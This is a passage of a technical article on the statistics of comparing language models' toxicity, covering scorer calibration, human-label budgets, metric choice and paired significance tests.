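Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, before relying on shared calibration. Shared calibration can still mislead when the interval for the difference in $J$ includes zero. This happened in mathematics, where it put Gemma 8.9 points behind (3.0 to 15.6) when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead.

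In toxicity evaluation, shared calibration can produce a large error even when $J$ is the same for both models. Suppose the scorer flags more of everything the aligned model writes, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. $J$ is 0.75, as for the base model, but shared calibration gives the aligned model a toxic rate of 10.7 per cent instead of 4, because the gain in sensitivity applies to only 4 per cent of the texts and the loss in specificity applies to the other 96. A toxicity tester should therefore compare the two specificities directly. With 500 labels per model, the 5-point gap here is nearly three standard errors and would probably be detected. A 1-point gap would not, though it still shifts the corrected difference by about 1.3 points.

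### How many human labels rare toxicity needs

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how rare toxicity is. The table gives the approximate number of labels on randomly chosen texts that a tester needs per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true reduction at the 5 per cent significance level. It uses Chen and colleagues' variance formula and assumes a sensitivity of 0.80, unlimited scored text and independent samples from the two models.

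| True toxic rates (base, aligned) | Human labels alone | PPI++, specificity 0.95 | PPI++, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 4% | 280 | 165 | 95 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 1,950 | 1,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 23,000 | 21,300 |

An ordinary scorer reduces the labelling needed by about 40 per cent when 10 per cent of outputs are toxic, but by almost nothing when only 0.2 per cent are, because nearly everything it flags at that rate is a false alarm.

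Sensitivity is even harder to estimate. A random sample of 500 texts from a model with a 1 per cent toxic rate contains about five toxic ones. If the scorer flags four of them, the estimate is 0.80, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.99.

Labelling a larger share of the high-scoring texts than of the rest gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. If 1 per cent of 10,000 continuations are toxic, a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag 575 texts. A tester with 1,000 labels can label all 575 and a random sample of 425 from the other 9,425. The standard error of the estimated toxic rate is then about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 1,000 texts chosen at random. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 toxic texts the scorer missed, because the sample of 425 will contain only about one of them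 and each text in that sample is weighted to represent about 22.

The analysis must weight the labels to undo this selection, as Welbl and colleagues did when they oversampled high scores. Without weights, the same 1,000 labels would give estimates of about 0.99 for sensitivity and 0.46 for specificity.

Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing labels between toxic and non-toxic texts assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. For the aligned model in the main example, it gives about five non-toxic texts per toxic one. Minimising their variance formula directly gives a ratio of 18, which is not far from the 24 in a random sample. Finding extra toxic texts to label would therefore barely improve the Rogan-Gladen estimate, because most of its uncertainty comes from estimating specificity.

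When labels are scarce, a tester can also accept a little bias to reduce noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range, which is based on the labelled data and narrows as labels accumulate. A version that does this separately for texts where the judge is more confident and texts where it is less confident reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels.

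All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Welbl and colleagues' raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48, and if raters are more forgiving of polite contempt than of swearing, the corrected scores will understate the aligned model's toxicity. Mixing the two models' texts and hiding which model wrote each one helps, although raters may still recognize the model by its style.

Labelling a random sample of replies is impractical at the low rates of toxicity that developers now estimate for ordinary use. OpenAI estimated from a simulation that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 contain harassment, and detecting a halving of that rate would take roughly 550,000 human labels per model. In practice, people can check only the replies that a scorer has flagged. This removes false positives but doesn't count the toxic replies that the scorer missed, so the comparison is fair only if the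 scorer's sensitivity is the same for both models.

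## Summary metrics: from many scores per prompt to one number per model

If a tester samples 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, the scorer returns 25,000 scores per model. Published comparisons usually reduce these to one or two numbers, and the choice of metric can determine which model looks less toxic.

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts, $k$ continuations per prompt and a threshold $t$. The mean toxicity score and the toxic rate average over all the continuations:

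$$\text{mean score} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij} \qquad \text{toxic rate} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[s_{ij}\ge t]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability use only the highest score for each prompt:

$$\text{expected maximum} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j s_{ij} \qquad \text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_j s_{ij}\ge t\right]$$

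| Metric | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean toxicity score | How high do continuations score on average? |
| Toxic rate, or toxic fraction | What share of continuations is toxic? |
| Toxicity probability | For what share of prompts is at least one of $k$ continuations toxic? |
| Expected maximum toxicity | How high is the worst of $k$ scores, averaged over prompts? |

Papers don't always use these names in the same way. Kini and colleagues report a "toxicity probability" that is a toxic rate, the share of responses scoring at least 0.5. Their 28 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B can't be compared with Gehman and colleagues' 88 per cent for GPT-2 on toxic prompts, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25.

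The alignment effect $\Delta$ is a difference between average toxicities, so the mean score and the toxic rate estimate it directly, and extra continuations only make the estimate more precise. Toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity describe the worst of $k$ attempts, so changing $k$ changes the quantity being estimated. They suit a product that shows several suggestions at once, or a developer worried about a single offensive reply.

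### How two metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders

In this invented example, each model writes two continuations for each of four prompts, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, scores | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.70 |
| Prompt 2, scores | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.60 |
| Prompt 3, scores | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Prompt 4, scores | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 |
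| Mean toxicity score | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Toxic rate | 37.5% | 50% |
| Toxicity probability | 75% | 50% |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The aligned model looks worse on the mean score and the toxic rate but better on the other two metrics. It writes more toxic text than the base model, but in response to only two prompts, compared with three for the base model.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's early GPT-3 models, which are all now obsolete. The table shows their results on HELM's toxic prompts, with five continuations per prompt, after Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts.

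| Base → instruction-tuned | Toxic rate (%) | Toxicity probability (%) | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada → text-ada-001 | 8.5 → 5.4 | 28.7 → 15.2 | 0.348 → 0.266 |
| babbage → text-babbage-001 | 8.3 → 9.5 | 26.5 → 25.1 | 0.347 → 0.308 |
| curie → text-curie-001 | 8.9 → 9.0 | 28.3 → 21.5 | 0.352 → 0.301 |

Instruction tuning did not change curie's toxic rate, but it lowered toxicity probability by nearly seven points. Among prompts with at least one toxic continuation, curie averaged 1.6 toxic continuations out of five and the tuned model, text-curie-001, averaged 2.1, so the tuned model's toxic text came from fewer prompts. For babbage, toxic rate rose and toxicity probability fell, but the fall amounts to about three prompts out of 220 and could easily be noise.

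### How the number of continuations changes the result

If every continuation has the same chance $p$ of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among $k$ is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The first two rows of the next table use this formula. In the other three, only some prompts ever lead to toxic text. The $k=1$ column gives the toxic rate, and all figures are percentages.

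| Chance that a continuation is toxic | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=25$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every prompt | 2.0 | 9.6 | 39.7 | 86.7 |
| 1% on every prompt | 1.0 | 4.9 | 22.2 | 63.4 |
| 20% on a tenth of prompts, 0% on the rest | 2.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% on a tenth of prompts, 0% on the rest | 1.0 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 20% on a twentieth of prompts, 0% on the rest | 1.0 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

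If every prompt has the same chance of a toxic continuation, halving that chance from 2 to 1 per cent lowers toxicity probability by 17 percentage points at $k=25$. The relative reduction shrinks as $k$ grows, from 50 per cent at $k=1$ to 44 per cent at $k=25$ and 27 per cent at $k=100$. *ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that caption or generate images, points out that toxicity probability approaches 100 per cent as $k$ increases. With enough samples per prompt, the metric can't distinguish a model that is rarely toxic from one that is often toxic.

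Expected maximum toxicity also rises with $k$. When Gehman and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 without a prompt, it was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100.

The simple formula overestimates toxicity probability when prompts vary in how provocative they are, as real prompts do. A prompt adds the same amount to toxicity probability whether one of its continuations is toxic or all of them are, so if all the toxic text comes from a tenth of the prompts, toxicity probability can't exceed 10 per cent. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, had a toxic rate of 8.6 per cent on HELM's toxic prompts. For five continuations, the formula predicts a toxicity probability of 36 per cent, but the actual figure was 27 per cent.

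The last three rows also show that toxicity probability depends on how alignment reduces toxicity. Alignment can cut the toxic rate from 2 to 1 per cent by halving the chance of a toxic output on every provocative prompt, or by eliminating toxic outputs on half of those prompts. At $k=25$, the first change lowers toxicity probability by only 0.7 points, and the second lowers it by 5 points.

Methods should therefore be compared at the same $k$. RealToxicityPrompts used 25 continuations per prompt for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, which steers GPT-2 with a toxicity classifier, because each continuation took 14 seconds to generate. On toxic prompts, PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability of all the methods, 0.49, compared with 0.59 for DAPT, which trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. If PPLM's figure is based on only 10 continuations per prompt, it should be compared with DAPT's at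 $k=10$. That could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.59, depending on how unevenly DAPT's toxic text was spread over the prompts, so the published figures don't establish which method worked better.

### Why a maximum collects the scorer's mistakes

The highest of 25 scores may belong to the most abusive text or to a harmless one that the scorer misjudged. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the scorer wrongly flags 5 per cent of its texts. If the false positives are independent, the model's toxicity probability at $k=25$ is 72 per cent. In practice they tend to cluster, because several continuations of one prompt can contain the same misleading word. The figure would then be lower, though never below 5 per cent.

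A single scoring error can determine a prompt's result. In 2020, Perspective API gave "Are you developing an IoT product" a score of 0.78, according to Pozzobon and colleagues. If a model had written that sentence once in 25 attempts, the prompt would have counted as toxic regardless of the other 24. The worked example of the toxic rate in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, marks only one continuation as toxic, "son of an immigrant grocer," which is a false positive.

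Perspective may also make more mistakes on model output than on human text. RealToxicityPrompts reports a manual check in which three of its researchers agreed with 88 per cent of Perspective's verdicts on 100 web documents but only 80 per cent on 100 GPT-2 texts. The samples are too small to show whether the difference is real.

Welbl and colleagues found, using human ratings, that false positives make up a larger share of high scores as alignment removes genuinely abusive text. Expected maximum toxicity therefore has a floor above zero that depends on the scorer, and a well-aligned model that reaches this floor may appear to have stopped improving even if it hasn't.

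### What a threshold discards

The toxic rate and toxicity probability depend only on which side of the 0.5 threshold each score falls, so a score of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99 but differently from 0.49. Suppose 50 of a base model's 1,000 continuations score 0.52 and alignment lowers them all to 0.48. The toxic rate falls by five percentage points, but the mean score falls by only 0.002. If the 50 scores instead fall from 0.95 to 0.55, the toxic rate doesn't change.

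In Kini and colleagues' results, the mean score and the toxic rate rank two models in opposite orders. Under system prompts that prohibited toxic content, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 had a mean score of 24.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 12.1 per cent of its answers reached the toxicity threshold of 50. Qwen3-4B in thinking mode had a lower mean, 19.5, but a higher toxic rate, 17.3 per cent. The first model probably wrote many answers that scored well above zero but below 50.

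Reporting the toxic rate at several thresholds shows whether a result depends on texts that score near 0.5. Averaging the toxic rate over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives the mean score, because a text that scores 0.62 exceeds 62 per cent of the thresholds. Averaging toxicity probability in the same way gives expected maximum toxicity.

Wang and colleagues use this kind of averaging in their metric, WInToRe. It subtracts the toxic rate of a model's outputs from that of its inputs and averages the result over a series of thresholds, so a higher value means a less toxic model. They argue that it also reflects toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity. But with many thresholds, it is the mean input score minus the mean output score. If two models receive the same inputs, the input term cancels and only the difference in mean output scores remains, which doesn't describe the worst case.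 In their test of image-captioning models, WInToRe reverses the ranking of the three models with the lowest toxicity probabilities.

Default thresholds also differ between software tools. The LangFair library from CVS Health counts a text as toxic at a score of 0.3 or higher by default, while Hugging Face's toxicity measurement uses 0.5, so a text scoring 0.4 counts as toxic only in LangFair.

Papers differ on whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues' paper counts a continuation as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, but their code requires a score above 0.5, as Pozzobon and colleagues noticed. Among later papers, *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) uses "at least", while Welbl and colleagues and *Aya Model* use "above". The difference rarely matters for Perspective, whose scores have many decimal places, but it can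 matter a lot when a language model is the judge. If the judge rates texts from 1 to 7 and the tester rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, a rating of 4 becomes exactly 0.5, and the choice of rule determines whether every text with that rating counts as toxic.

### Why the original and HELM figures cannot be set side by side

The original protocol draws 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts, using nucleus sampling with a top-p of 0.9. HELM draws five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, takes the score of the first span and uses the toxic rate as its main metric. Stanford's AIMS lab, which republishes HELM's results, reports a sampling temperature of 0.9 and warns that these results aren't directly comparable with the original metrics.

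Both protocols have been used to test the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model davinci. Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 87 per cent on toxic prompts and 50 per cent on non-toxic ones, while HELM reported 30.5 and 11.7 per cent. If all the prompts in each group were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, raising the number of continuations $k$ from 5 to 25 would bring HELM's figures to 84 and 46 per cent. Since prompts vary, the real increase would be smaller. The number of continuations therefore explains much of the gap but probably not all of it, and the rest could come from the sampling settings, the choice of prompts, the span scoring or changes in Perspective.

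HELM's protocol also treats repetitive models differently. Pozzobon and colleagues found that HELM's default requests set top-k to 1, which leaves only the most likely token at each step. If a provider's API gives that setting priority, all five continuations are likely to be identical. HELM counts identical toxic texts once but still divides by five, so a prompt with five copies of the same insult has a toxic rate of 20 per cent instead of 100.

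This may have helped Cohere's models, which took most of the top places in HELM's toxicity ranking. On toxic prompts, the published toxic rate of six of its eight models is one-fifth of their toxicity probability, to within rounding, and the other two are close. For example, command-medium-beta has a toxic rate of 1.8 per cent and a toxicity probability of 9.0 per cent. Five identical continuations per prompt would produce exactly this ratio. If that is the cause, counting every copy would raise the eight models' toxic rates from 1.4–2.2 per cent to 7–11 per cent, about the same as GPT-J's. The copies also lower toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity, because five identical texts give a model only one chance of a high score.

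A tester who has stored 25 scores per prompt can at least remove the difference in $k$. If $m_i$ of the 25 continuations of prompt $i$ are toxic, the chance that a random five of them include at least one toxic text is

$$1-\binom{25-m_i}{5}\bigg/\binom{25}{5}$$

If a prompt has 25 scored continuations, the chance that a random five of them include at least one toxic continuation is 20 per cent when one of the 25 is toxic and 71 per cent when five are. Averaging this chance over the prompts gives the toxicity probability at $k=5$ without generating any new text. Five stored scores per prompt are not enough to calculate the toxicity probability at $k=25$, because a prompt with no toxic text in five attempts may still produce some in 25.

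## Confidence intervals and significance tests for paired prompts

Continuations of the same prompt tend to get similar scores. For example, a prompt about a bar fight may produce abusive text most of the time, while one about earplugs may almost never do so. Another continuation of the same prompt therefore adds less information than a continuation of a new prompt, and a tester who treats 25 continuations of each of 1,000 prompts as 25,000 independent observations will report error bars that are too short. The unit of analysis is the prompt, because the tester sampled the prompts separately.

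How much less depends on the within-prompt correlation $\rho$, the correlation between the verdicts on two continuations of the same prompt. At a $\rho$ of 1, 25 continuations are worth no more than one. With $k$ continuations per prompt, the variance of the toxic rate exceeds that of independent texts by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1+(k-1)\rho$$

Suppose 10 per cent of the continuations are toxic and $\rho$ is 0.3. The design effect is 8.2, so the 25,000 texts carry as much information as about 3,050 independent ones. The standard error of the toxic rate is 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.19 if the tester treated all the texts as independent.

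Averaging the 25 scores for each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 1,000 averages accounts for $\rho$, so the tester doesn't need to know its value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this and warns against pooling all the answers. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, he found a standard error of 1.34 points when he grouped questions by passage and 0.44 when he didn't.

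Prompts can form groups too. A set that contains the same prompt in ten languages, or one sentence rewritten for several subjects, has fewer independent items than rows, so the independent unit is the original prompt. Gugg and colleagues used clustered standard errors for their rewritten prompts, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, for the same reason.

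### More prompts or more continuations

The variance of a model's average has a between-prompt part, $\sigma_b^2$, which reflects how much prompts differ in provocativeness, and a within-prompt part, $\sigma_w^2$, which reflects the luck of sampling:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)$$

More prompts shrink both parts, while more continuations per prompt shrink only the second. In the example, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.027 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.063.

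| Prompts | Continuations per prompt | Texts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25,000 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.53 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 | 0.28 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 25,000 | 0.19 |

Increasing the number of continuations per prompt from 25 to 100 quadruples the number of texts to generate and score but barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 25,000 texts over 5,000 prompts halves the standard error.

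Estimating the two parts separately takes at least two continuations per prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each version of each question once, so it could not separate run-to-run noise from the effect of rewording. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares two ways of estimating within-prompt noise from five runs on 100 questions. Taking the spread of the five overall averages is far less reliable than measuring the spread on each question and averaging those spreads. In his simulation, the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second.

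Repeated runs on the same prompts can't measure the variance between prompts. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested models on 120 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with two random seeds and describes the results as highly stable. One version of Llama-2-7B had a toxic rate of 92.5 per cent with one seed and 93.1 with the other. But both runs used the same 120 prompts, and the standard error from the choice of prompts could be up to 2.4 points. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty. He notes that OpenAI, which resamples attempts per problem in its system cards, warns there that this can make intervals too narrow.

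Whether between-prompt variance counts as error depends on the claim. The formula for $\Delta$ defines the alignment effect on these 1,000 prompts only, and for a claim about that effect, only within-prompt variance matters. For a claim about prompts of this kind in general, both within-prompt and between-prompt variance matter. According to Messing, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, treats the effects in these two cases as separate quantities to estimate. Most published claims about alignment are general, so the intervals below include both kinds of variance.

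Lowering the temperature to 0 removes the variance within prompts but can increase the variance between them. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions, which resampling cannot reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

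### The paired difference

In this invented comparison, a base model and its aligned version each answer the same 1,000 prompts once, at temperature 0.

| | Aligned: toxic | Aligned: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: toxic | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Base: not toxic | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The toxic rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent. To find the standard error of that 4-point fall, the tester subtracts the base model's result from the aligned model's on each prompt, which gives 50 values of −1, 10 of +1 and 940 of 0, and divides their standard deviation by the square root of 1,000. With $b$ prompts toxic only for the base model and $c$ only for the aligned one,

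$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N}-\left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06-0.0016}{1{,}000}} = 0.76 \text{ points}$$

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −5.5 to −2.5 points. A tester who had only the two totals would have to treat the models as separate samples:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90+0.06\times0.94}{1{,}000}} = 1.21 \text{ points}$$

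The unpaired interval is −6.4 to −1.6, and matching the precision of the paired one would take 2.5 times as many prompts. Pairing is more precise here because 50 prompts led both models to produce toxic text, and those results reflect the prompts rather than a difference between the models. Readers can't work out that overlap from the totals in a published table, so researchers should publish the results for each prompt, or at least the paired standard error.

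When both models sample several continuations, the variance of the paired difference is, in Miller's notation,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\omega^2$ measures how much the true alignment effect varies from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' within-prompt variances. Pairing cancels the provocativeness that the two models share, but not their sampling luck, so extra continuations are worth more in a paired comparison than for a single model. The next table assumes toxic rates of 10 and 6 per cent on 1,000 prompts, a $\rho$ of 0.3 for each model and a correlation of 0.8 between their underlying toxic rates on the same prompt.

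| Continuations per prompt | Unpaired standard error (points) | Paired standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.66 | 0.31 |

In real evaluations of many pairs of models, Wang also found that sampling noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions once he had paired the results. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison with one answer per question could detect was about 11 points. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers per question lowered it to between 2 and 4. But all his data came from tests with right and wrong answers, and the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ for toxicity.

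### McNemar's test, the bootstrap and permutation tests

McNemar's test applies to one yes-or-no verdict per prompt from each model. It ignores the prompts on which the models agree and asks whether the others split evenly:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{40^2}{60} = 26.7$$

If alignment made no difference, a value this large would occur less than once in a million tries. Gugg and colleagues used a version with Edwards' correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring and gives 25.4 here. When $b+c$ is small, the tester should use the exact version, which calculates the probability that $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly.

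McNemar's test assumes that the prompts are independent. It does not suit 25,000 pairs made by matching the two models' continuations in order, first with first and so on, because that matching is arbitrary and pairs from the same prompt aren't independent. The test also doesn't estimate the size of the difference between the models, so its result should be reported with a confidence interval for that difference.

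The bootstrap works for almost any metric. The program randomly draws 1,000 prompts from the set of 1,000, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each prompt together with all of its continuations from both models and recalculates the difference. It repeats the draw and the calculation 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. For the 4-point fall, this interval would be close to the one from the formula, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. It is more useful for a relative reduction, such as the 40 per cent fall from 100 to 60 toxic prompts, which has an interval of roughly 27 to 51 per cent.

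The program should not also redraw the continuations within each prompt if the metric is expected maximum toxicity. A random redraw of 25 continuations misses the highest-scoring one 36 per cent of the time, which biases the maximum downwards. If human labels are used to correct the scores, the program should also resample the labelled texts, as Fiedler does separately from the test items.

A permutation test estimates how large a difference would arise by chance if the labels "base" and "aligned" were interchangeable. The program swaps the two models' results on about half the prompts, chosen at random, recalculates the average difference and repeats the process. With one verdict per prompt, this is the same as the exact McNemar test. With average scores, it uses their full range. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but its null hypothesis is that the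 two models behave identically on every prompt, which is stricter than having the same average.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between paired scores by absolute size, then compares the sum of the ranks for increases with the sum for decreases. It assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically, which toxicity scores often violate. Suppose alignment adds a polite preamble that raises the score by 0.01 on 90 of 100 prompts, and removes real abuse on the other ten, lowering the score by 0.60. The average falls by 0.051, almost three standard errors. The Wilcoxon test instead gives a highly significant increase, because the ranks of the 90 small increases add up to more than those of the ten large decreases. The test is therefore a poor choice when a few prompts account for most of the toxicity.

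### Mixed models

A mixed model describes every individual verdict and estimates the effect of alignment and the variation among prompts together. For yes-or-no verdicts, a common form is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{1-P(\text{toxic})} = \beta_0+u_i+(\beta_1+v_i)\,A$$

where $A$ is 1 for the aligned model and 0 for the base model, $u_i$ is the provocativeness of prompt $i$, and $v_i$ is how far the alignment effect on that prompt departs from the typical effect $\beta_1$. The model assumes that $u_i$ and $v_i$ follow bell curves. That is doubtful when most prompts never lead to toxic text and a few often do. A tester who leaves out $v_i$ also assumes that alignment changes the log-odds equally on every prompt, and the standard error will be too small if it doesn't.

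The coefficient $\beta_1$ is also easy to misread, because it describes the change in odds on a single prompt. In the worked example, the odds ratio within prompts is $c/b$, or 0.2, while the odds ratio between the two overall toxic rates is 0.57. Reading the 0.2 as an 80 per cent reduction in toxic text would overstate the reduction by a factor of two. To estimate $\Delta$, the tester must convert the fitted model back into toxic rates and average them over the prompts.

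Mixed models are most useful when the design has more layers than prompts and continuations. Messing fitted one to verdicts from three language-model judges on 141 replies to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7 per cent. Having one judge score more replies would average out these disagreements, but not the error from that judge's overall strictness. In his safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than his corrected ones. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49 per cent, with nine times as many judge calls. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, cut it by only about 5 per cent more,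 with 120 times as many calls.

In data from Chatbot Arena, Messing found that confidence intervals based on one judge and one wording became less trustworthy as the sample grew. The intervals should have contained the average over all his judges and wordings 95 per cent of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they did so 78 per cent of the time. More data only narrowed the intervals around one judge's verdict.

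These figures apply to a single average. In a comparison of two models, a judge's overall strictness largely cancels out. A tendency to be stricter with one model than with the other does not cancel out, and Messing's model omits it. Three judges are also too few to estimate the variation between judges well. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated data, estimated the variance between three judging models at 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

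### A Bayesian model that treats shared prompts as separate samples

Hawkins and colleagues compared their base and tuned models with a Bayesian method that uses the continuous toxicity scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. It assumes that the score $y_{ij}$ of text $i$ from model $j$ comes from a t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails:

$$y_{ij}\sim t(\nu,\mu_j,\sigma_j)$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the centre of model $j$'s scores, $\sigma_j$ is their spread, and $\nu$ controls the tails, which are heavier when $\nu$ is lower. The researchers gave $\mu$ a weak standard normal prior and $\sigma$ a weak half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 10. They then estimated the range of plausible values for $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and called a difference credible if that range excluded zero.

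They gave two reasons for preferring this to a chi-squared test or z-test. First, generative models can easily produce so much text that a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Second, turning a continuous score into a yes-or-no verdict throws away information, which statisticians have long criticised.

Kruschke (2013) designed the method for two groups in *Bayesian estimation supersedes the t test*. *How to compare two groups with robust Bayesian estimation* (2017) describes it as comparing two independent groups, such as patients who received different treatments. Hawkins and colleagues gave every model the same 2,400 prompts, so their groups are not independent. If the models' scores rise and fall together across prompts, as they usually do, treating the groups as independent makes the range for the difference between models too wide, and the analysis can miss real differences.

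The shape of the scores is a bigger problem. The blog Publishable Stuff (2014) explains that this method uses the t distribution to describe the data themselves, whereas the ordinary t-test uses it only for the average. The t distribution is symmetric and unbounded, but toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, with most near 0 and a small cluster near 1. The distribution's heavy tails limit how far outliers move the centre, and here the outliers are the toxic texts. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 scores are below 0.01 and 100 are around 0.9. The average is about 0.09, but if $\nu$ is estimated from the data, the fitted centre will be close to 0.005. Removing 40 of the toxic texts would lower the average by about 0.036 and barely move the centre. But a slight shift in the scores of the 900 harmless texts could produce a credible difference.

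The credible difference on severe prompts between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its German variant may be an example. An unpaired interval for the gap between their toxic rates is 1.5 ± 2.2 points, which includes zero. The continuous scores may have captured a real change that the threshold hides, or the credible difference may come from small score changes in harmless text. Plotting the scores would help distinguish these explanations.

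The study's main finding doesn't depend on the t-model. The smallest of the four overall reductions from base to tuned model, 2.9 points for Llama-2-7B, is nearly four standard errors even without pairing. Averaging the paired differences in scores and bootstrapping over prompts would have kept the data continuous, as the researchers wanted, while also using the shared prompts.

A Bayesian analysis of verdicts can use the four counts in the paired table directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses a uniform Dirichlet prior, which amounts to adding 1 to each count, for other metrics based on four such categories. In the worked example, this prior gives an interval of −5.5 to −2.5 points, the same as the paired formula.

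### Statistical significance and practical size

Hawkins and colleagues were right that trivial differences can be statistically significant. If two models disagree on 2 per cent of the 99,442 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is enough. But a Bayesian interval with weak priors narrows with more data just as a confidence interval does, so it will also eventually exclude zero when the difference is trivial. The solution is to decide before the test which differences are too small to matter. Kruschke's method allows for this with a range of values around zero that count as practically equivalent to no difference, but checking only whether the interval includes zero ignores that range.

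A tester might decide in advance that toxicity must fall by at least 2 points to make alignment worthwhile. The interval of −5.5 to −2.5 meets that requirement because it lies entirely below −2. A developer who wants to show that a software update has not changed toxicity by more than half a point would need an interval entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. A non-significant result isn't enough, since a small test can miss a large change.

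Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built such a tolerance into a test that runs while the data arrive. It works like a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets, prompt by prompt, that the two models' toxicity scores differ by more than the tolerance. If they don't, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent, so the tester can check after every batch and stop once the bettor has 20 units. With an ordinary test, checking five times as the data come in and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5 to about 14 per cent.

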